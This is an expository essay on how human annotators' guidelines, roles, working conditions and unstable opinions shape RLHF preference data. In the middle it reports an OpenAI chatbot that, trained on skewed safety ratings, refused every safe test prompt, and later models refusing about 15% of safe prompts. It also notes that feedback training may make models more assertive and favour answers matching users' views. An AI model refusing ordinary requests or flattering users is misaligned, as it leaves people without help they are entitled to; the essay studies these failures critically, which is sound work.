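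Annotators following prescriptive guidelines can agree closely and still give wrong labels. A kappa of 0.78 measures how consistently 20 people applied the guidelines, and if the guidelines omit some form of abuse, all 20 may miss it.

Both approaches are also hard to carry out. A representative picture of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and one project that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 examples. Whoever writes prescriptive guidelines has to foresee the cases. Facebook's leaked guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and no guidelines cover every case, so annotators still sometimes have to use their own judgement. The advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that outsiders can read the standard and object to it if the company publishes it.

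### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether guidelines are good depends on what the developer wants from the annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) identifies three roles annotators can play and argues that developers often mix them up.

When annotators act as an extension of the designers, they judge responses that the designers don't have time to judge themselves. Annotators should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also gave lower priority to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if the aim is for annotators to reproduce the researchers' judgements.

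Annotators in the role of evidence know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The designers can still disagree, but it would be irrational to ignore the annotators.

When annotators act as an authority, they have the standing to decide, like a small legislature. The developer then has a reason to follow their verdict even if it thinks the verdict is mistaken. In Coyne's view, a lone contractor lacks this standing. To have it, the annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be guided by them.

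Suppose again that 70% of annotators prefer the short message about the lunch break and 30% prefer the longer reply. The right way to handle this split depends on the annotators' role.

| Role | What the 70–30 split means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some annotators have misread what the designers want | Ask the designers, correct the labels and clarify the guidelines |
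| Evidence about facts | Some annotators are wrong about the world | Rely on experts, or on the majority of many independent judges |
| Evidence about opinion | The community is divided | Keep the 70% as the finding |
| Authority | The representatives disagree | Settle the matter by a fair procedure, such as a vote, perhaps with safeguards for minorities |

The usual quality checks fit some of these roles much better than others. Testing annotators against the designers' answers suits extension. Inter-annotator agreement is a sensible check for both extension and facts, because each has an answer that annotators can converge on. But an annotator who disagrees with the others about what is offensive may be reporting the minority view accurately, and a developer who removes that person makes the survey worse.

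Prescriptive guidelines suit extension, while descriptive guidelines suit authority or evidence about opinion. Neither approach fits factual questions well. These have a right answer, so personal taste is irrelevant, but whoever wrote the guidelines may not know that answer. A nurse who judges medical advice needs instructions on how to check a claim and what to do when unsure, but should otherwise be free to use their own judgment.

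Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a project work against each other. Anthropic's 2022 team, for example, chose to "simply let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", but also discussed hard cases with them on a Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' views with the independent judgement they had hired the workers to provide. Coyne admits that this may have been necessary in practice.

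Another failure, fragmentation, occurs when the instructions don't convey any particular role. At one point, OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might take this as a question about company policy and another as a question about public opinion, which is a separate problem from annotators interpreting "helpful" differently. Coyne suggests, but doesn't test, that such confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low in this kind of work. The hate speech experiment gives the idea some support, since giving annotators only a definition did not improve agreement.

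Developers can also misdescribe the annotators' role. If a company says it trusted independent annotators, but it wrote the guidelines and dismissed annotators who disagreed with them, it appears to have handed over responsibility for the result while keeping control of it. The number of annotators then doesn't show how many people's values the labels express.

### Traces of the instructions in the data

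Examples in instructions can shape the data even when they are meant only as illustrations. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language, whose questions crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 61% of the collected questions had the same pattern. In one dataset, every example about the duration of events used "How long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions on that topic, although there are many other ways to ask.

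When the researchers compared questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets, the dominant pattern was much less common without them. This suggests that the pattern doesn't simply reflect how people ask such questions. Models trained only on questions with the pattern also did worse on test questions without it. A smaller model scored 56 on test questions that had the pattern and 42 on those that didn't, while a larger model scored about 55 and 50.

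These workers wrote questions and did not judge responses, so the finding applies most directly to the prompts and ideal answers that contractors write for language models, and only by analogy to preference labels. Annotators who have seen "No" score 4 and a full sentence score 3 will probably favour short answers elsewhere, but Parmar and colleagues did not test for this kind of effect.

Omissions from the instructions can matter as much as what they include. In an OpenAI project, annotators ranked responses to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some of them, presumably picturing an American user, favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that the number would not have helped users in other regions.

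A less obvious omission had a larger effect. OpenAI gave annotators a set of prompts, some of which a chatbot should refuse and some of which only sound dangerous. The annotators knew the company's policies and had done similar work for months. For each prompt, they collected four responses and rated them from 1 to 7, following detailed rules for a good refusal. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and its ordinary helpfulness data, then used it to train a chatbot, which refused every safe prompt in the test set.

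Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the mix of examples. The instructions told annotators to collect diverse responses but did not specify how often safe prompts should include a refusal for them to rate low, and only a third did. As a result, the reward model's training data contained three times as many refusals with high ratings as with low ones, and the model gave refusals to safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. The safety ratings had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the training data.

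Every one of those ratings may have been correct, but the annotators had rated a biased set of responses. Annotators who work on one prompt at a time can't see that the whole collection lacks something, so splitting the work hides this kind of error from the people best placed to correct it. The team fixed the imbalance by replacing one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. Even then, the larger model trained on human ratings refused about 15% of safe prompts when researchers checked it, compared with 2% for a model trained on helpfulness data alone.

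### Splitting one judgement into criteria

A developer can replace a vague term such as "harmful" with a list of specific rules. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, a chatbot that looks up information and cites its sources. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", each of which an annotator could understand without reading the others. Annotators tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind supplemented these judgements with a separate task in which annotators chose the best of several responses.

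To test whether specific rules were worth using, the team collected 1,078 conversations. In about half of them, annotators tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule, and in the other half they looked for harm of any kind. Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the harm rules and against one general rule that forbade harmful statements. On a measure similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

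The specific judgements also trained better classifiers. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that received the text of each rule ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the same conversations with only a general label of safe or unsafe. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Specific rules also drew annotators' attention to problems that people tend to forget. Annotators looking for harm in general rarely tried to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though the rule against it was on the list in front of them.

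However, a checklist can't cover what its author did not think of. Among 566 conversations in which annotators probed for harm in general, Glaese and colleagues found at least 19 with harms that none of the specific rules covered. That is only 3%, but annotators asked only about the specific rules would have recorded those conversations as harmless. Agreement was lower on the general question, perhaps partly because it let annotators object to things DeepMind had not anticipated.

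Coyne counts Sparrow as an example of evidence, because whether a response breaks a stated rule is close to a factual question. That seems right for each individual judgement. But DeepMind chose the rules, so the annotators supplied evidence about whether the chatbot met DeepMind's standard. Splitting "harmful" into rules moves the decision about what counts as harm from the annotators to whoever writes the rules.

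For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA split the overall judgement into attributes rather than rules. The main argument for this is that scoring verbosity separately can counter the bias towards long answers, because the model can learn to distinguish length from quality. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06.

In NVIDIA's data, specific criteria did not always produce more agreement. After NVIDIA's filtering, kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness, which the guidelines define as overall quality, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. This is partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, and kappa tends to be low when ratings vary little. Still, Sparrow does not show that smaller questions are always easier. "How complex is this language, from 0 to 4?" is a much less clear question than "Does this offer financial advice?"

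Annotators who give five scores may not be making five separate judgements. Helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. This may be accurate, since wrong answers are usually unhelpful, but annotators may also have formed one impression and entered it twice. Similarly, raters of film recommendations hardly separated trust from satisfaction.

### Who sets the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so someone has to combine the criteria again. For their smaller reward model, Wang and colleagues evaluated responses with this formula:

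score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

It ranks the short answer about religious comments above the other one when we use the ratings from NVIDIA's guidelines. The last column shows the result if verbosity counts in a response's favour by the same amount.

| Response | Ratings, in the order of the formula | Total with verbosity at −0.4 | Total with verbosity at +0.4 |
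|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Full sentence | 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 6.7 | 8.3 |

The annotators' ratings are the same in both columns, but the two answers rank in the opposite order. The full sentence wins when the weight on verbosity is above 0.05. Someone checking 500 paragraphs would want "No", while someone pasting the answer into a report might want the sentence. The annotators have described both answers accurately, and which of these users the model will serve depends on the formula.

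NVIDIA's researchers did not get their weights from annotators but chose those that best reproduced the verdicts in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one response is already labelled as better. The trade-off between brevity and detail therefore reflects the choices of the people who built that benchmark. When the researchers trained chatbots, they kept only helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and gave verbosity no weight.

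A weighted sum also gives a point on one criterion the same value whatever the other ratings are. In another example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a response to a request for ways to prevent and treat eczema claims that the condition may be a sign of a tainted body and soul. The example ratings are 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 1 for verbosity. The formula gives the response 2.7 points, half of them for coherence, so a garbled version with the same other ratings and a coherence of 0 would score only 1.35. Clear writing doesn't improve false medical advice, though, and may well make it more persuasive. A person comparing whole responses can take this into account, but the formula would need an extra term for it.

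Mu and colleagues show one way to preserve such interactions. They broke OpenAI's safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it refuses, that it apologises or that it is judgmental. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the ordinary reward model's score, the φᵢ are mainly those probabilities and the wᵢ are weights. A refusal is good when the user asks for malware and bad when the user asks how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. No single weight on "refuses" would work for both, so the researchers wrote separate rules for different kinds of request. They also defined combinations, so that an ideal refusal must decline and must also avoid scolding the user.

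The researchers ranked types of response from ideal to unacceptable and had a computer find final weights that reproduced the ranking. When they set simple weights by hand instead, the models generally refused more safe requests. The fitted version refused about 3% of safe prompts, compared with 15% for the model trained on human ratings, though it also produced slightly more unsafe content. The method suits policies that someone can spell out, and the researchers expect it to be harder to apply to something like essay quality. It also concentrates the decision about values even further, because the researchers labeled just 518 responses themselves and assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on the policy.

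Annotators also weigh criteria when they simply choose between two responses. An annotator who picks "No" over the full sentence has decided how much brevity should count, but the label doesn't record that decision. Pooling the choices of 1,000 annotators mixes 1,000 unrecorded sets of weights, and a formula replaces them with one set that anyone can inspect. For extension, the formula is an improvement because the designers can state their priorities directly. For evidence about opinion, and still more for authority, people's priorities are part of what the developer wants to learn, and fixing a formula in advance loses that information.

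Developers can reduce the loss by storing the separate ratings and postponing the choice of weights. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), for example, uses HelpSteer2's attributes to define a range of targets instead of one fixed combination. Developers can also ask annotators for an overall verdict and compare it with the separate ratings to estimate how much weight annotators gave each criterion.

Coyne recommends separating the criteria and choosing the annotators' role for each. Designers would normally decide tone, judgments of offensiveness would require evidence of the community's opinion, and representatives of the public would decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Coyne concedes that this leaves open how to resolve conflicts between the criteria, but replies that any single overall score already contains some weighting, and that developers can again ask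 who should decide it. This is fair, but a developer who follows the advice still needs a numerical weight for verbosity.

### Ratings and comparisons

Developers also choose whether annotators rate one response at a time or compare two. Ratings have an advantage because comparisons determine only the gap between scores for the same prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than one that scores 2 on another. With a fixed rating scale, annotators can also give two harmful answers a 0 instead of having to choose between them.

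Comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses and then say which was better and by how much, or that neither was valid. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is evidently too coarse to record many preferences.

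The choice of format made little difference to the resulting reward models' scores on RewardBench. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, the best model trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7, and a combination of both reached 94.1. Training on the other four attributes as well as helpfulness lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.4. The benchmark only tests whether a model picks the right response from a pair, so its scores are weak evidence of whether separate ratings preserve information that other users might need. Training on written reasons did not help either. A model that learned to write the annotators' justifications before giving a verdict scored 88.1, while a similar model that learned only the verdicts scored 90.0. This slightly weakens the case for collecting reasons with every label, though reasons could still help people who read them.

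Labels could differ even when benchmark scores are similar. To look for such differences, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's early dataset. Two students judged each item. They rated each response for quality from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, with the option of no preference. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague to allow for personal interpretations. They then converted the ratings into preferences, so that a response with a 4 beat one with a 3.

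| Judgements compared | Same verdict | Opposite preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, rating against comparing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, one judgement was a tie and the other was not. The first two rows do not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. More surprisingly, the last row shows that students who switched format reversed their own preference in 12% of cases, almost as often as two different students contradicted each other when both were rating.

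The format also affected which items caused disputes. The researchers called an item ambiguous when its two judgements were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the two formats' sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. A developer who discards disputed items as inherently unclear would therefore discard largely different items depending on the format. Combining the labels from both formats didn't settle the disputed cases.

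Dsouza and Kovatchev then replaced the students with language models and inferred each model's preference from how predictable it found each response. Most pairs of models agreed closely with each other (kappa above 0.8) but only moderately with the students. The models and the students also disagreed among themselves about different items, with an overlap below 0.07. These models were small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with size, so today's best models might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of quality, since the models agreed with one another far more than the students did without coming any closer to the students' views.

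The researchers conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure related but different things. This is plausible, because people rating a response may consider whether it is good enough, while people comparing two responses tend to focus on how they differ. But the study can't fully establish this, because no student judged the same item twice in the same format. Some of the reversals may have come from students who would have changed their minds even if the format had stayed the same.

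## How working conditions and unstable opinions shape the answers

The simplest way to find out whether a label records a settled view is to ask the same person the same question again. Preference datasets rarely include such repeats, since each one costs as much as a new comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is an exception and reports a small retest in which participants made the same choice 68% of the time after three days. Agreement was higher for strong preferences than for slight ones. When participants had called one response much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The researchers excluded slight preferences when they fitted and tested their model.

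The 68% also roughly indicates how reliable a single label is. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, independently. The two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this simple model, about one label in five goes against the person's usual choice. These participants were judging answers to their own questions in a half-hour task, so neither long shifts nor missing context about a stranger's question explains the inconsistency.

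Annotators are more consistent with themselves when the question is better defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. Their second ratings never differed from the first by more than one point. But they still disagreed with one another. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator apparently had a stable but different idea of when two texts mean the same thing.

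### Answers without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question on different occasions often gave answers with little relation to each other. He concluded that many of them had no opinion. Such people may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

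The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. The students who reversed their preferences when they switched between rating and comparing chatbot responses may have been doing something similar.

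Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences at all before debating how to combine them. Alongside non-attitudes and constructed preferences, they describe measurement artifacts, which are answers that reflect a fault in the task or a lapse of attention. When comparing the two responses about the lunch break, an annotator who doesn't care how people write to their managers, and clicks only because the form requires it, produces a non-attitude. One who picks the short message in the morning while thinking about tact, and the longer reply in the afternoon while thinking about workers' rights, is constructing a preference. One who misreads which response is on the left produces a measurement artifact.

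An ordinary label can't distinguish these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues write r(x, c) for a person's answer about item x under conditions c, including the wording, the order of the responses and the time. The underlying preference can be 0, 1 or ∅ (no preference). A dataset normally contains answers given under only one c, and people whose preference is ∅ still choose a response. Asking again under different conditions helps identify them, but a forced choice can still mislead, because someone who has thought hard about two responses and holds the opinion that they are equally good will also look random on a retest.

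Retests don't detect annotators who read a criterion differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and a third practical, and each may apply their reading consistently for months. This seems to have happened with the annotators who rated similarity of meaning. To find such differences, a developer has to ask annotators how they understood the question, or check whether groups of annotators respond to the same items in different patterns.

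The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A developer who finds that annotators disagree about what "helpful" means should define the word. Training a separate model for each annotator would only preserve the confusion. Non-attitudes are best left out of the training data. A constructed preference may still be worth learning from. Ghafouri and colleagues accept picking A in 75% of contexts as a real but weak preference. But the model shouldn't learn to base its preference on which response came first.

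### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

To find out how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for a chatbot to fulfil various requests. The researchers used software to find similar prompts and counted a person's two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the usual shifts in a person's scores. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

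Both rates include some reasonable differences in scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts and identical responses, and a person may reasonably score different responses differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks which personal details it keeps about pupils. An annotator who rated the second 20 points higher adds to the 35.7%, although the paper's appendix classes that answer as consistent. The same is true of 106 of the 240 cases counted. For the three pairs whose prompts mean the same thing, the two ratings were more than 15 points apart 29% of the time. The paper also gives a rate of about 55% for a wider set of 44,000 PRISM pairs, so the result depends heavily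 on which pairs count as equivalent.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once and gave it scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers read and classified each case.

| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
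| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person: 63 and 85 |

PRISM participants scored several responses side by side, so someone who rated the same greeting terrible one day and perfect another may have seen it next to a warmer response the first time and a broken one the second. The score would still be unreliable as an absolute measure, but the person's ranking of the responses could have been consistent.

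The classification rests on the researchers' own reading. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual questions, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as support for their categories, but the argument is partly circular because they had used the type of content to assign the categories. And because they selected cases for inconsistency, the 57% can't tell us what share of all labels are non-attitudes. If non-attitudes occur mostly in exchanges like "Hello" and "Thank you", they waste money but do little harm to a model's values. The neutral answer about Kanye West is more worrying, because a reward model learns from such scores whether to take sides.

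The three PluriHarms pairs with equivalent wording help separate random error from systematic bias.

| What both prompts ask for | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose two ratings differed by over 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to look for weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

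About as many annotators changed their minds about the app as about the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a developer with 100 ratings would hardly notice them. For the reactor, one wording made the request seem 15 points more harmful on average, and adding annotators would not average out that difference. One annotator rated the first version of the reactor request 100 and the second 0. However, a single researcher judged the two versions equivalent, and the first mentions "ignoring alarms", which some annotators may have had good reason to find worse.

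### Whether inconsistent annotators lean one way

Unstable answers would do less damage if inconsistent annotators were on average as strict as everyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms with a different measure. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and computed for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random

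A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are systematically more permissive and that pooling everyone's labels therefore makes the result more permissive.

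Another possible explanation is that the prompts within a theme differ in severity. An annotator who notices these differences can have as high a ratio as one who wavers. Suppose one annotator rates all five prompts in a theme, from mild to grave, at 90. Another rates them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, an average of 70. If their ratings vary similarly overall, the first has the lower ratio and the harsher average, but the second may be distinguishing more carefully between the prompts. Removing the second annotator would make the pooled ratings harsher without making them more reliable. The exact repeats in PRISM don't have this problem, but there are too few to show a direction.

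The researchers also simulated small projects by drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of the verdicts. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% therefore appears to combine the two counts, and keeping only the more consistent annotators would flip about 11%. That is still a large effect for a screening rule that outsiders would never hear about, though the simulation doesn't show which verdicts were right.

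Developers could not easily have spotted the inconsistent annotators in advance, because age, education, politics, income and psychological measures predicted almost nothing about who would be inconsistent. The ratio varied more than four times as much between themes as between annotators, which suggests that some topics are hard for most people to judge consistently, and replacing the annotators would not change that.

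### Whether ordinary methods can cope

Averaging enough labels can produce very stable estimates of preferences, even when individual people waver. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people want advertising to appear in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97, where 1 would mean identical results. But averaging also makes a shared bias repeatable. Splitting the reactor ratings in half, for example, would probably have shown much the same effect of wording in both halves.

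A more technical reply is that statisticians already have models in which some annotators or items are noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers could use these, but object that a non-attitude contains nothing to recover, while a constructed preference partly reflects the conditions under which the person gave it. This objection is weaker than it looks because a model can give a useless label zero weight, though someone must first collect repeat labels to show that it is useless.

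Carelessness is the simplest explanation for unstable answers. In another of the 44 cases, an annotator gave a score of 91 to a response that only echoed the prompt, almost certainly without reading it. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and the type of content. The themes result supports them, because careless annotators should be careless on every theme.

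Checking whether annotators' views are stable adds little to the budget of a large project. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. But they also want at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, so each person would have to judge roughly 200 to 400 items. The 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT could easily have judged that many, but participants in a project like PRISM, with about five conversations each, could not. Splitting the work that finely makes it nearly impossible to learn whether any one annotator has stable views.

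Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model to test whether removing or down-weighting unstable labels improves it, so the most practical question remains open. They also accept that human preference data may matter less as developers turn to answers that a computer can check, though people still decide what counts as acceptable or safe.

### Timers, pay and training

The instability described so far arose in research studies with relatively short tasks. Commercial annotators often work under more pressure. For the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), a union for workers at Google's parent company (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time spent waiting for tasks.

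Of these workers, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Sometimes workers are paid only for the estimated time. A worker at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. Other Telus workers in the report earned $14 an hour. At that rate, someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7 an hour. A former worker on the platform Outlier had projects that allowed about five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. On some projects, a task expired if it ran past its maximum time, and the worker was paid nothing for it.

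This pressure comes from how companies divide the work. A vendor can set a standard time and price only if it treats the tasks as interchangeable, but a two-line message and a ten-paragraph legal explanation take very different amounts of time to read. The timer therefore discourages careful reading most when the response is longest.

Workers were also unsure what their employers wanted. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% found them very unclear. One rater had to reach 97% accuracy using instructions that didn't cover the range of responses. An annotator in that position has good reason to guess which answer the checker will accept. The label then records that guess, even if the developer wanted the annotator's own opinion.

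According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. But that figure matches everyone who did not answer "never", so the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more is more informative. Google reportedly made this problem more likely in late 2024, when it stopped telling raters to skip specialised responses if they lacked the expertise and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. In Converse's terms, the company removed something close to an "I don't know" option.

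Testimony like this is good evidence about the rules people work under and the incentives those rules create, but weak evidence about label quality. The organisers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the union has an interest in better conditions. Respondents' jobs ranged from moderating content to writing it, so only some of them compared chatbot responses, and nobody checked their labels. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of all poor or unusable work. To measure the effect of a timer, researchers would have to give the same comparisons to similar workers with and without one.

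Better conditions would not remove all the instability. Participants in the memory experiment worked a much shorter session for about the same hourly pay as the median worker in this survey, and they still changed their minds about a third of the time.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions could also push labels in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the preference work, or from earlier shifts labeling violent and abusive material for the same vendor.

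Suppose annotators give a fraction f of the labels in this altered state, and that it raises the probability of choosing the more validating response by δ. If p₀ is the probability without stress, the pooled probability is

p = p₀ + fδ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the split between two evenly matched responses shifts from 50–50 to 53–47, and the gap between the reward model's scores for them moves by about 0.12. In an idealised form of training, this multiplies the odds that the policy writes the favoured response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a small but consistent shift can have a visible effect.

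Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and conditions within each group produce a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. This correlation makes the average less precise but does not by itself bias it, so the shift fδ is a separate problem.

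The proposal contains no data from preference raters, and its numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference work. They rely on research showing that mood affects judgement and on reports of psychological strain among content moderators. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since an exhausted annotator might equally lose patience with long expressions of sympathy. A developer that keeps timestamps and worker IDs could test the idea by checking whether choices drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, while allowing for changes in topic and guidelines. Outsiders can only look for unusually validating language in finished models, and companies may have built in that language on purpose.

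### Judging by length, confidence and polish

Annotators who have no opinion or no time still have to choose, and like raters who don't know who is asking, they can fall back on how a response looks. A longer answer looks more thorough, and a confident one looks better informed. These shortcuts often work for human writing, because people who know a subject tend to write about it fluently, but they work less well for language models, which can be fluent about anything.

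In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked annotators to mark errors. Annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Agreement with the user can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

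Hurried annotators do far more damage when they all take the same shortcut than when they click at random. Suppose 70% of careful annotators would choose the short message about the lunch break, and 30% of all labels come from people in a hurry. If the hurried annotators click at random, the short message still gets 64% of the votes. If they always choose the longer response, its share falls to 49% and it loses. Each of them may be working alone and in good faith, and the developer would see nothing odd in the labels.

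Asking annotators to score specific qualities separately can limit the problem. HelpSteer2, for example, has a separate score for verbosity. But an annotator who hasn't checked the facts may still base the correctness score on how confident the response sounds. To catch this, a developer has to include confidently written responses with known errors and see which annotators find them.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

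Some annotators save time by letting a chatbot do the work. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had fired several contractors for it. One contractor said people lose their jobs for it "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and blamed the lack of any joy in the work. This contractor also shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with "authenticity". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

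Nobody has published a count of these cases, and the number of dismissals would depend on how good the reviewers are at spotting them. Internal instructions tell reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, certain punctuation habits and work submitted suspiciously fast. They are also not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, so that contractors don't learn to hide it. Most of these signs appear only in written work such as critiques. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better, waits a minute after reading its answer and then clicks on that response leaves almost no evidence.

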